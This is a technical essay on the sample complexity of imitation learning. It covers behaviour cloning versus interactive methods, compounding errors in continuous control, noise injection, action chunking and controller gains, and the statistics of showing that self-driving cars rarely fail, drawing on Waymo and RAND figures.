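If all steps share one rule, DAgger's bound is μH · log M/N, which improves on cloning's only if μ is below R/H. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1, and prove that every algorithm, including DAgger, has an expected gap of at least a constant times H/N on it, even if the algorithm can query the expert and knows the dynamics.

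A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose one run in N takes place in fog, the fog lasts for the whole run, and the two candidate policies differ only in what they do in fog. There is about a 37% chance that none of the N demonstrations contains fog. If none does, the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess makes every foggy run worse by H units. The expected gap is about 0.18 · H/N. Interaction doesn't help, because the expert can only label foggy states when there is fog.

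Interaction can still help in some problems. Foster and colleagues prove that it does when each step has a separate rule, because μ then takes the place of R in the bound. It can also help when the expert's early actions are very complicated to copy but any mistake is easy to correct at the next step. In another of their examples, the learner can reach a state that reveals which policy the expert follows, but the expert never goes there. Cloning and DAgger therefore don't benefit, and only an algorithm that explores deliberately does. They call the last two constructions somewhat contrived.

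Counting labelled states instead of whole runs gives a more practical case for interaction. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) analyses STAGGER, a version of DAgger that collects one label per round. With L labels, its gap is at most about μH · log M/L. If an interactive label costs C times as much as one step of a recorded demonstration, the same budget buys CL/H demonstrations, for which cloning's bound is about RH · log M/(CL). Ignoring constants, interaction has the better bound if C is below R/μ. With μ = 5 and rewards of up to 1 per step, this threshold is 20 at a horizon of 100 and 200 at a horizon of 1,000.

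Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated locomotion tasks with 1,000 steps per run. On several of them, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labelled states, although the advantage was smaller on the easier tasks. However, their comparison does not count the runs needed to collect the labels. Each label comes from a fresh run of the current policy, so 10,000 labels require 10,000 runs with an unfinished controller. Li and Zhang also propose a hybrid that first uses ordinary demonstrations to rule out every policy that contradicts them, then collects labels. They prove that its guarantee is not much worse than that of either source alone, and in one constructed problem it needs strictly less data than either.

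### Experts who vary their actions

One recording is enough to show what a deterministic expert does in a given state. If the expert's choices vary, the learner has to estimate how often the expert makes each one, such as whether a driver takes the left lane 50% or 60% of the time. The error of an estimate from N runs shrinks only as 1/√N.

For such *stochastic* experts, Foster and colleagues prove that the gap of log-loss cloning is at most a constant times

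√(σ² · log(M/δ)/N) + R · log N · log(M/δ)/N

The variance σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the expected return. It is the sum, over the steps of a run, of the average squared difference between the value of the action taken and the expert's average value in that state. If both lanes are equally good, choosing between them at random adds nothing to σ², and the gap shrinks almost as fast as it does for a deterministic expert. If the choices strongly affect the return, σ can be as large as R.

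In that worst case, with rewards of up to 1 per step, keeping the gap below 10 units takes on the order of 100 · log M demonstrations at a horizon of 100 and 10,000 · log M at 1,000. A deterministic expert would need to give on the order of 10 · log M and 100 · log M. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm, interactive or not, can avoid the slower rate in general. The number of demonstrations needed again grows linearly with the horizon if no single action raises or lowers the expected return, relative to the expert's average, by more than a fixed amount.

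Human drivers don't respond identically every time, so an engineer who records people should plan for the slower rate unless the variation has little effect on the return.

### The Walker2d and Atari experiments

Foster and colleagues also tested whether cloning gets worse on longer tasks. They used Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure walks by controlling its joints, and the Atari shooting game BeamRider. Both tasks can run for more steps without becoming harder. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards to keep the expert's average at 1.

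For a given number of demonstrations, the gap on Walker2d was about the same at every horizon. On BeamRider it shrank as the horizon grew, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples. If every step earns a fixed reward, a constant gap on this scale corresponds to a gap that grows linearly with the horizon, so the results fit the middle column of the table.

Performance did get worse with length on two other tasks, slightly for a toy car avoiding obstacles and clearly for a language model closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer tasks requiring more complex experts, and the norms of the experts' network weights did increase with length.

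The setup matched the theory's assumptions closely. In Walker2d and BeamRider, the expert was a neural network that always took its average or most probable action, and the learner had the same architecture. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a long task doesn't by itself make cloning fail, but they don't test an expert that the learner can't copy. They also measured average reward, which can hide rare failures.

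On Walker2d, Foster and colleagues found that log loss on held-out data closely tracked the policy's reward. When they trained with squared error instead, policies with roughly the same held-out error could earn quite different rewards, so the choice of loss matters for anyone who relies on held-out recordings.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

Sometimes no policy in the class matches the expert everywhere. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the examples of a car whose perception system may not recognise a hand gesture at an intersection that a human driver can understand, and robots whose bodies can't reproduce human movements.

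A cloned policy's error can grow with the horizon, H. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measure how far a policy's distribution over whole runs is from the expert's, using the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the two are identical. If the best available policy is at distance d, log-loss cloning can return one whose distance is on the order of Hd, even with unlimited data. For d = 0.0001, that is about 0.01 at a horizon of 100 and 0.1 at 1,000. If the available policies give zero probability to something the expert occasionally does, cloning can fail completely, even though one of them is good.

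Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a factor of H is unavoidable for any method that trains on a sum of separate losses for each step, and for some interactive methods. Their proof uses a problem in which d is 2^(−H), or about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 steps, which is still negligible when multiplied by 100. The narrower result about log-loss cloning is therefore more worrying in practice. They also describe an estimator that avoids the factor of H by comparing policies on whole runs, but it takes too much computation to be practical. For one simple class of models, they show that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant, under a standard assumption from cryptography.

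This makes interaction more important than it is when the expert is in the class. A learner that has to make some mistakes should make them where they do little harm, and recordings of the expert don't show where that is. DAgger's bound of μHp′ doesn't assume that the expert is in the class. If the best available policy still makes mistakes in the states DAgger visits, p′ includes them, and the gap grows linearly with the horizon as long as μ stays fixed.

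Known dynamics can replace practice runs. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a method that uses them to compare how often each policy and the expert visit each state and take each action there. If D is the total difference for the closest available policy, the gap is at most 3D/(1−γ), plus a term that shrinks as 1/√N. With D = 0.01, the first term is 3 units out of 100 for γ = 0.99 and 30 out of 1,000 for γ = 0.999. The method considers every available policy, so it is mainly a proof of what is possible.

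Their practical alternative is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that starts practice runs from states in the expert's recordings. This can go wrong if the learner can't reach those states by itself. For example, a humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without ever being able to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that it helps to add starting states that cover what the best available policy would visit, taken from other data such as imperfect robot runs. Starting a run halfway through a manoeuvre is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a road.

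Sometimes earlier observations can supply part of the missing information. If a driver slows down after hearing a siren, a recording without sound doesn't show the reason, but the preceding seconds may show other cars pulling over. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, develops a method that learns from this history. The method also corrects for hidden factors that create misleading correlations. In airline sales data, for example, prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so a model trained without information about the season may predict that raising prices increases sales. Shao proves convergence rates for the method, but they depend on assumptions about how the hidden factors work. The history doesn't help if nothing in the recording reflects what the expert saw.

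Even when the expert is in the class and nothing is hidden, the argument about whole runs counts an action only as the same as the expert's or different. That works for choosing a lane, but a steering angle can take any value in a range. Steering 2.01 degrees where the expert steers 2.00 is usually harmless, but it counts as a disagreement at every step, so the bound allows the policy to lose the entire return. A useful guarantee has to account for the size of the error, and in some systems even a tiny error grows exponentially with the horizon.

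## Why continuous control can make small copying errors grow exponentially

With continuous actions such as steering angles and motor torques, more demonstrations shrink the learner's errors but almost never remove them. Suppose the expert's steering depends only on the car's position across the lane. Both are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and the steering never changes faster than the position. With N recordings at random positions, the learner can draw a line through the recorded points and be off by only about 1/N at a typical position. But the line is almost never exactly right between those points, so the learner and expert disagree at almost every position, however large N is. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove a formal version of this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*.

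The favourable bounds for log-loss cloning give no useful guarantee here, because they too treat any difference between two deterministic actions as a complete mismatch.

### Incremental stability

If each step multiplies the distance between the learner's car and the path the expert would have driven by 0.9, a 1 mm deviation fades away. Even if the learner makes a new 1 mm error at every step, the total deviation never exceeds 1 cm, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If each step instead multiplies the distance by 1.1, a single 1 mm deviation grows about 13,800 times in 100 steps, to nearly 14 metres.

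Control theorists call a system *incrementally stable* if two nearby runs draw together again after a disturbance. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong, exponential version. Let x₁, x₂, … and x′₁, x′₂, … be the states of any two runs, and u₁, u₂, … and u′₁, u′₂, … their actions. There must be constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, at every step t,

‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + C(ρᵗ⁻¹‖u₁ − u′₁‖ + ρᵗ⁻²‖u₂ − u′₂‖ + … + ‖uₜ − u′ₜ‖)

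The first term is the remaining effect of the difference in starting states. The other terms are the remaining effects of each difference in actions, with older differences counting for less. The car with the factor 0.9 satisfies this with C = 1 and ρ = 0.9.

A system is stable *without feedback* (control theorists say "in open loop") if the formula holds when the actions are fixed in advance. It is stable *under the expert* ("in closed loop") if the formula holds while the expert responds to the state, where u and u′ are now disturbances added to the expert's actions. An upright broomstick on a moving hand is stable only under the expert.

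The growth factor matters because copying errors shrink slowly as demonstrations are added. Suppose the error falls in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of demonstrations. In the constructions of Simchowitz and colleagues, α = s/k for an expert whose policy is a function of k variables and has s well-behaved derivatives. With s = 2, α is 1 for two variables and 1/2 for four. Cancelling a 13,800-fold growth takes 13,800^(1/α) times as many demonstrations as would be needed if deviations kept their size. That is 13,800 times as many for α = 1 and 190 million times as many for α = 1/2. With α = 1/2, every further 50 steps multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by 13,800.

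*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of incremental stability in imitation learning theory to two papers from 2022. Tu and colleagues studied how the degree of stability affects what a learner can achieve with limited data, and Pfrommer and colleagues gave conditions under which errors don't build up. Both methods have demanding requirements. The first needs a way to check whether a policy keeps the system stable, and the second needs information about how the expert's action would change if the state changed slightly.

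### A stable expert and an unstable copy

A system can be stable under an expert but unstable under a near-perfect imitator. Suppose a car's deviation from the lane centre grows by a factor of 1.5 per step if nobody steers, and the expert's steering subtracts 1.0 times the current deviation from the next one, so that the deviation halves at each step. If the expert always stays in the centre, every recording shows zero deviation and zero steering. An imitator whose steering subtracts only 0.4 times the deviation matches every recording, but once something pushes the car off the centre, its deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 per step.

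The expert's stability describes how the expert responds to disturbances. When the imitator is in control, its errors act as state-dependent disturbances that can grow as fast as the deviation from the expert's trajectory.

If the *imitator* keeps the true system stable, the problem disappears. Let L be the largest change in the imitator's action per unit change in the state, and suppose the cost per step changes no faster than the state and action do. Simchowitz and colleagues show that

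imitation gap ≤ C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) · E

where E is the imitator's average error in the expert's states, added up over the run. With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, an average error of 0.001 per step over 100 steps costs at most 3 units out of 100. A learner that knows the dynamics could search only among policies that satisfy the stability condition, although the search might take too much computation. Without the dynamics, it can't tell which policies those are.

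### Two systems with identical recordings

Simchowitz and colleagues use this difficulty to derive lower bounds by constructing two systems that produce the same recordings but need different policies. The following pair comes from their construction, with numbers filled in for one free parameter. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and the policy adds an action to each.

| | Next x | Next y | Expert's action on x | Expert's action on y |
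|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.5x + 0.75y + action | −0.75x + action | −1.5x − 0.75y | 0.75x |
| System 2 | −0.875x + 0.75y + action | action | 0.875x − 0.75y | 0 |

Each system is stable both without feedback and under its own expert. In system 1, x alone would grow by half at each step, but its effect on y counteracts this growth.

Every recording that starts near the origin has x = 0. From these starting points, both experts apply −0.75y to x and nothing to y, and both systems land exactly on the origin, so the recordings are the same.

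A smooth policy that copies this behaviour applies roughly ax − 0.75y to x, where the recordings don't determine the number a. The −0.75y term cancels the pull that kept system 1 stable, so each step multiplies x by 1.5 + a. In system 2, each step multiplies x by a − 0.875. For deviations to shrink, a must lie between −2.5 and −0.5 in system 1 and between −0.125 and 1.875 in system 2. These ranges don't overlap, so no value of a works for both systems. The best compromise still multiplies deviations by about 1.19 per step in each system, or by about 29 million over 100 steps.

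For the error to grow, the learner must also first deviate in x, so the other half of the runs start in a separate region where the expert's action follows a complicated smooth function. The expert moves from there to the origin in one step. The learner has learned the function only approximately, so it misses the origin by its copying error, which then grows.

A policy that always does nothing would keep both systems stable, but in the runs that start near the origin it would let y push x off course, which the expert prevents. The learner therefore either accepts a fixed error in those runs or risks exponentially growing error in the others.

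### How far the lower bounds reach

The table gives the three main results without constants, where e is the copying error a good learner can reach on the expert's own runs.

| System without feedback | Policies covered | Lower bound on the error in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Smooth and memoryless, with any random noise independent of the state | 1.05^H · e, up to a fixed cap |
| Stable | Also many policies whose noise depends on the state, if their average action is smooth | 1.05^H · e, or an error that shrinks more slowly with N than e does, whichever is smaller |
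| Possibly unstable | All policies, including those with memory | 2^H · e, up to a fixed cap |

The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at a horizon of 100 and 17,000 at 200. The results restrict the policy but not the method that finds it, so those in the first row cover behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning without practice runs, and methods that know the true cost. The growth in the first row happens with at least a constant probability, while in the second row it may come from very rare runs, which the measure of error gives extra weight.

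The result in the third row requires a high-dimensional system. The theorem applies to horizons up to ½e^(d/8), where d is the number of state dimensions, so a horizon of 100 takes at least 43 dimensions. In one dimension, a policy with memory can avoid this exponential growth. If a deviation is multiplied by either +1.5 or −1.5 and the learner doesn't know which, it can try the correction for one sign and then the other. One of the two removes the deviation completely, after it has grown by at most a factor of 3.

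Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on their stable construction. During ordinary cloning with squared error, the held-out error fell while performance in deployment got worse. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system is stable without feedback and the effects of random actions die out. Diffusion Policy, which draws actions from a learned probability distribution, did better than ordinary cloning, and improved further when it executed several actions in a row without new state measurements.

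These are all worst-case results. Any learner of the stated kind that doesn't know the dynamics and can't practise will fail on some system in the family, but a real robot may be nothing like that system. The results do rule out a general guarantee for smooth policies that assumes only a smooth expert and a stable system.

### An unstable plasma

The correction can also be missing in a physical model. A plasma is a gas of charged particles, and in a fusion reactor small ripples in its density can grow through the electric field they create. In *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas*, Xia, Li and Mou (2026) study an expert that sees the position and velocity distribution of all the particles and applies an external field that exactly cancels the plasma's own field, so the ripples die away.

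In Xia and colleagues' example, ripples at two wavelengths would grow without control, but every run starts with only the first. They construct a policy that cancels the first, does not correct the second, and adds a small constant error ε at the second. The second wavelength never appears in the expert's runs, so the policy's error on those runs is exactly ε. When the policy is in control, the error starts a ripple that nothing suppresses, and the field grows roughly as ε · e^(0.257t) until it is large. Making ε ten times smaller delays this growth by only about nine units of time.

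This result is narrower in one respect than the lower bounds above, because it proves only that a policy with a tiny cloning error can fail. A learner might still find a better policy with the same error. Xia and colleagues also prove that if the error is small on the policy's *own* runs, instability grows only polynomially. In their simulations, a version of DAgger kept the plasma stable for longer than cloning did.

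By contrast, in a finite-dimensional linear system where the expert's states vary in every direction, a sufficiently small cloning error guarantees that the imitator is stable too. If a linear policy is nearly right at states spread out in all directions, its response to deviations must also be nearly right.

### Recording how the expert recovers

Spread-out recordings also help in nonlinear systems. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert keeps the system stable, both policies are smooth, and the expert's states at each step after the first have a probability density that varies gradually over some region. The copying error must first fall below a threshold. After that,

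imitation gap ≤ constant · H · (copying error + √q)

where q is the probability that the state lies outside that region or close to its edge. The system doesn't have to be stable without feedback. The guarantee is weak in numbers, though. With a two-dimensional state, C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and the remaining constants set to 1, the constant in front is 16,000. Since the gap can't exceed H anyway, the bound is informative only if the copying error and √q add up to less than 1/16,000. More demonstrations don't reduce q.

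A skilled driver stays close to the lane centre, so they don't naturally produce such recordings. Zhang and colleagues therefore analyse *noise injection*, in which the engineer adds random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations.

1. In half of the runs, let the expert act normally.
2. In the other half, add noise of size σ to each action before the system executes it.
3. Record the action that the expert intended, without the noise.
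4. Train by ordinary cloning on both halves together.

In the lane example, the noise pushes the car off the centre and the recordings show how strongly the expert steers back. Zhang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant,

trajectory error ≤ (H/σ²) · copying error

Both errors are squared distances summed over the run, with each step's contribution to the trajectory error capped at 1. The copying error is averaged over the mixture of clean and noisy runs. The bound requires that the expert keep the system stable, that the dynamics and both policies be smooth, and that the noise level σ stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. Within that limit, doubling σ cuts the bound to a quarter. Under a further condition on the distribution of errors, the bound no longer depends on the horizon once there are enough demonstrations.

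The noise and the imitator's errors both enter the system through actions, so the noise spreads the recordings most in the directions where errors would grow fastest. The noise therefore doesn't have to reach every possible state.

The noise-free half of the runs matters because noise shifts the average path in a nonlinear system. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which a learner trained only on noisy runs keeps an error on the order of σ⁴ with high probability, although a single noise-free run would identify the expert's policy.

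On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, noise injection performed about as well as two interactive methods, DAgger and DART (an earlier method that adapts the noise to the learner's errors), even though it collected all its data before training. When the noise moved each action by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, recording the intended actions improved performance, but recording the noisy ones was catastrophic. Once there were enough noisy runs, the share of clean runs made little difference. On a simulated humanoid, noise injection was more reliable than DAgger and DART.

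The noise is harmless in a simulator, but on a road the expert has to drive a car whose steering keeps jerking. Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in all directions may not suit highly dexterous robots. Their proof also assumes smoothness, but some controllers aren't smooth, and the assumption fails whenever a robot hits something.

### Rounding the actions

Engineers can also bring back exact matching by rounding. Many recent robot models sort each action into one of a finite number of bins and predict the bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. Log-loss cloning then works as it does for discrete actions, but the rounding adds an error of its own, which can build up over the run. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, bound the combined effect when small changes in actions have a fading influence on the expert's runs. For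 an expert whose rounded actions are random, the gap is at most about

H · √(log(M/δ)/N) + H² · r

where M is the number of candidate policies, one of which is the rounded expert, and r is the average rounding error. The probabilities that each candidate gives to the bins must change gradually with the state. With r = 0.001, the second term is 10 units out of 100 at a horizon of 100. At 1,000 steps it reaches the maximum of 1,000, and no number of demonstrations reduces it.

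A deterministic expert violates the condition on gradual change, because its rounded action jumps from one bin to the next. With evenly spaced bins, however, a small enough change in the state moves the action by at most a few bin widths. The rounding term then shrinks to the order of H · r, but only if the expert reacts weakly to deviations. For a system with C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, Cao and Xie's condition requires the expert to change its action by less than 0.1 units per unit of deviation, which excludes many experts who correct their course quickly.

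Bins that a neural network learns from the data can be much worse than even bins. Cao and Xie construct a stable system and a learned set of representative actions whose average rounding error on the expert's runs is tiny. Yet rounding the expert's actions to this set loses a fixed fraction of the return, even with unlimited data. This happens because the learned set only has to be accurate in the states the expert visits, and rounding takes the system to other states. They therefore recommend even bins.

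They also propose a method that avoids the smoothness condition. The learner fits a model of the dynamics, simulates the whole run from the starting state, and then executes the simulated actions without observing the real state. For a stable system, this reduces the rounding term from H² · r to H · r, which matches their lower bound. But the method requires a model that stays accurate over the entire run, so they suggest using it over shorter stretches.

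### Committing to several actions at once

*Action chunking* is a common form of this idea. The policy observes the state, predicts the next ℓ actions, executes them without observing the state again, and then repeats. In the two-system example, the imitator's feedback caused the growth, and both systems would have settled down without it. Chunking can therefore help there, even though it seems to go against the usual advice in control to use feedback as often as possible.

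Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking stops exponential growth in systems that are stable without feedback. Their theorem treats the policy as if it planned each chunk by simulating itself in an internal model of the system. The policy must keep this *model* stable, but the model doesn't have to resemble the real system. If the chunks are long enough, the real system is stable under the policy, and

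trajectory error ≤ constant · copying error

with a constant that doesn't depend on the horizon.

To see why the model can be wrong, compare two runs that start a chunk at a distance D from each other. Because the policy keeps its model stable, the two planned sequences of actions draw together, and their difference at the k-th action is at most L · C · ρ^(k−1) · D. The real system is stable as well, so it gradually forgets both the starting distance and these differences. By the end of the chunk the distance is at most

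(Cρ^ℓ + C²Lℓρ^(ℓ−1)) · D

For large enough ℓ, the factor in brackets is below 1, so the runs end each chunk closer together than they began it. With C = L = 1, this requires chunks of 3 steps for ρ = 0.5 and 35 steps for ρ = 0.9. The required length grows only logarithmically with C and L. Longer chunks bring little further benefit, and the robot can't react to anything unexpected until the chunk ends.

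The copying error in this bound measures how well the policy predicts whole chunks on the expert's runs. A policy with a poor internal model would usually have a large copying error, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it performs well. The theorem also assumes that the policy keeps its model stable, but ordinary training doesn't enforce this, which Zhang and colleagues name as a limitation.

In their experiments, policies learned a difficult simulated task, hanging up a tool, from 100 demonstrations by a deterministic expert that saw the full state. Executing somewhat longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate. Predicting many actions but executing only the first helped much less, so most of the benefit came from acting without feedback. On HalfCheetah, which isn't stable without feedback, chunking severely hurt performance.

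### Tuning the low-level controller

Chunking suits robot arms because the learned policy often outputs a target position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. The arm and controller together are stable even if the policy does not use the state. In the standard controller, how quickly errors shrink depends on two settings, or *gains*. Stiffness sets how hard the controller pulls the arm towards the target, and damping sets how strongly it resists motion.

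Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, calculates the effect of these gains for action errors that are independent from step to step. For a single joint in continuous time, the long-run variance of the position error is

σ² · stiffness / (2 · damping)

where σ² measures the strength of the action errors. A soft, strongly damped controller therefore passes on the least error. For one joint, the probability of ever straying more than a distance r from the expert's path is at most

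2(H + 1) · exp(−r²/(2GE))

E is the squared error on held-out recordings plus an allowance for how much larger that error may be in deployment. G measures how strongly the controller turns action errors into position errors. Ranking two controllers by held-out error alone can therefore put the worse one first.

Seo checked this on a simulated arm that picks up a can, training a separate network for each of the four settings and repeating this three times. All four settings used the same expert movements. "Left the path" means the arm's joints strayed too far from the expert's, whether or not the arm picked up the can.

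| Controller | Held-out error | Runs that left the path |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, strongly damped | 0.679 | 0% |
| Stiff, strongly damped | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| Soft, weakly damped | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| Stiff, weakly damped | 0.270 | 89.3% |

The setting with the lowest held-out error failed most often. Soft controllers make the expert's commands harder to predict, but with strong damping the policy still fails less often. Seo credits Bronars, Park and Agrawal with finding this pattern in experiments earlier in 2026.

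The analysis assumes that errors are independent, so it leaves out the danger shown in the two-system example, where the imitator's error grows with the deviation. It also treats the arm as linear near the expert's path, an approximation that fails when the gripper touches the can. Seo recommends pushing each trained policy slightly off course, measuring how far the deviation spreads, and multiplying the square of that figure by the prediction error. In the can task, this product separated the safest setting from the most fragile one, but Seo uses it only to rank controllers, not to estimate how often they fail.

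## Why rare failures take so many demonstrations and trials

An engineer who wants to show that a robot drops its load in fewer than one run in a thousand needs demonstrations that include the rare situations in which the policy could go wrong. The engineer then needs separate trials to show that the policy rarely fails.

### Recording a rare situation

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van in one drive out of 10,000. If drives are independent, the chance that N recorded drives contain no such moment is (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ. This chance falls to 5% after about 30,000 drives. At half an hour each, those drives take 15,000 hours and contain three examples on average.

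Three examples may be too few to learn from. To have a 95% chance of recording at least ten, you need about 157,000 drives. Cars also meet many kinds of rare situation. If there are 100 kinds, each occurring in one drive out of 10,000, then 30,000 drives will miss five on average. To have a 95% chance of recording every kind, you need about 76,000 drives.

Nobody has a full list of the kinds, but a method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough estimate of the share of future drives whose kind is absent from the recordings. Each recorded drive is classed by the most unusual thing that happened in it, and the number of kinds that appear exactly once is divided by N. If 60 kinds appear once among 30,000 drives, about one future drive in 500 will contain something the expert never demonstrated. The method works because, if one recorded drive is removed at random, the chance that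 no remaining drive is of its kind is exactly 60 in 30,000.

The bound for behaviour cloning with discrete actions also shrinks as 1/N. With a million candidate policies, limiting disagreement with the expert to one run in a million takes about 17 million demonstrations.

### Showing that failures are rare

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of its trials, independently each time. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and a worse policy has a smaller chance. To keep this probability at δ or below, the engineer needs

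n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p))

Since −ln(1 − p) is slightly larger than p, the simpler condition n ≥ ln(1/δ)/p is always enough. For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3. This gives the "rule of three", which says that after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

The exact formula gives 299 failure-free trials for a failure rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. For a rate of one in a million, it gives about 3 million trials, compared with the 18 million demonstrations that feature matching needed just to establish the expert's collision rate.

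The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure, as it does for guarantees from demonstrations. A policy that fails in 1% or more of trials has at most a 5% chance of passing, but the probability that a policy that passed has a failure rate below 1% also depends on how many of the tested policies fail more often than that.

If failures occur, the number of trials goes up:

| Failures seen | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 0.1% |
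|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

The team has to pick a row before it starts. Suppose it plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and continues to 473. The second chance raises the probability that a policy with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes from 5% to 7.6%. A team that wants a second chance can plan for it by allotting half of the 5% to each attempt. It then needs 368 trials with no failures, or 555 with at most one.

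Good policies often fail these tests too. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 26%. To pass reliably, a policy needs a true failure rate far below the 1% limit.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

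This claim takes the fewest miles to demonstrate, and a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing the test. Estimating the death rate takes more driving. After x deaths, the relative error of the estimate is about 1.96/√x at 95% confidence, so an error of 20% requires 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of success and 11 billion for an 80% chance.

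| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, so the rate is at most the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

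If the car is only 5% safer, the required test distance rises from 11 billion miles to 215 billion, because it grows with the inverse square of the difference. Kalra and Paddock call that figure almost ludicrous and conclude that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries.

These figures are optimistic because they rest on two assumptions. The first is that the death rate for human drivers is fixed, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The second is that miles are independent, but every car in a fleet may run the same software, so one bug can cause failures in all of them in the same week.

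### What Waymo's miles can show

Waymo's robotaxis have now driven almost exactly the RAND distance. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety data page. The page compares them with human drivers on similar streets in the same five areas, excluding freeways.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
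|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

These reductions are too large to be luck. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three extends only to about nine.

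Results from smaller subsets of the data are less certain. In a post about an earlier update, Waymo (2026) reports no serious crashes in Atlanta over 5.4 million miles, where human drivers would have averaged about 1.2. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none. The reductions in airbag and injury crashes in Atlanta were statistically significant, because those crashes are more common.

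Waymo has driven too few miles for a conclusive comparison of deaths, so it doesn't report one separately. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, an opinion piece that defends the company, counts two fatal crashes in the first 220 million miles and says neither person killed was riding in the Waymo. Two crashes in that distance are compatible with any rate from about 0.1 to 3.3 per 100 million miles. The national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles falls well inside this range, though the comparison is rough because the national rate counts deaths instead of crashes and includes freeways.

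The same article discusses a report critical of Waymo by the advocacy group Open Plans and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program. It found that Waymo had a higher rate of fatal and serious-injury crashes than New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars, with three in 220 million miles compared with 16 in 1.75 billion. The 95% intervals overlap, at 0.003 to 0.040 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the New York fleet, and the critics accept that the two rates may be comparable. The choice of benchmark matters more here than the choice of statistical test. Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 crashes per million miles is more than twenty times the New York fleet's rate, so the two sources probably count serious injuries differently.

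All of Waymo's rates are company figures, but they are based on crash reports that federal rules require and outsiders can download. Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports calls for more independent evaluation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has provided some. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the narrative of each reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was therefore 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

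The 64 crashes are enough to compare Waymo's overall crash rate with that of human drivers, but too few to compare the rates for many types of crash. Only three involved cyclists, so the estimate for those crashes is 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69 times. There were no deaths, but human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over that distance. Waymo's newer data, which cover more miles, include nine injury crashes with cyclists where the benchmark predicts 65. These data seem to show that Waymo's rate for such crashes is lower than the human one, at least by the company's own count.

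Teoh and colleagues also point out that nearly half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. They note that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A car can therefore do better than that average and still drive worse than a careful person.

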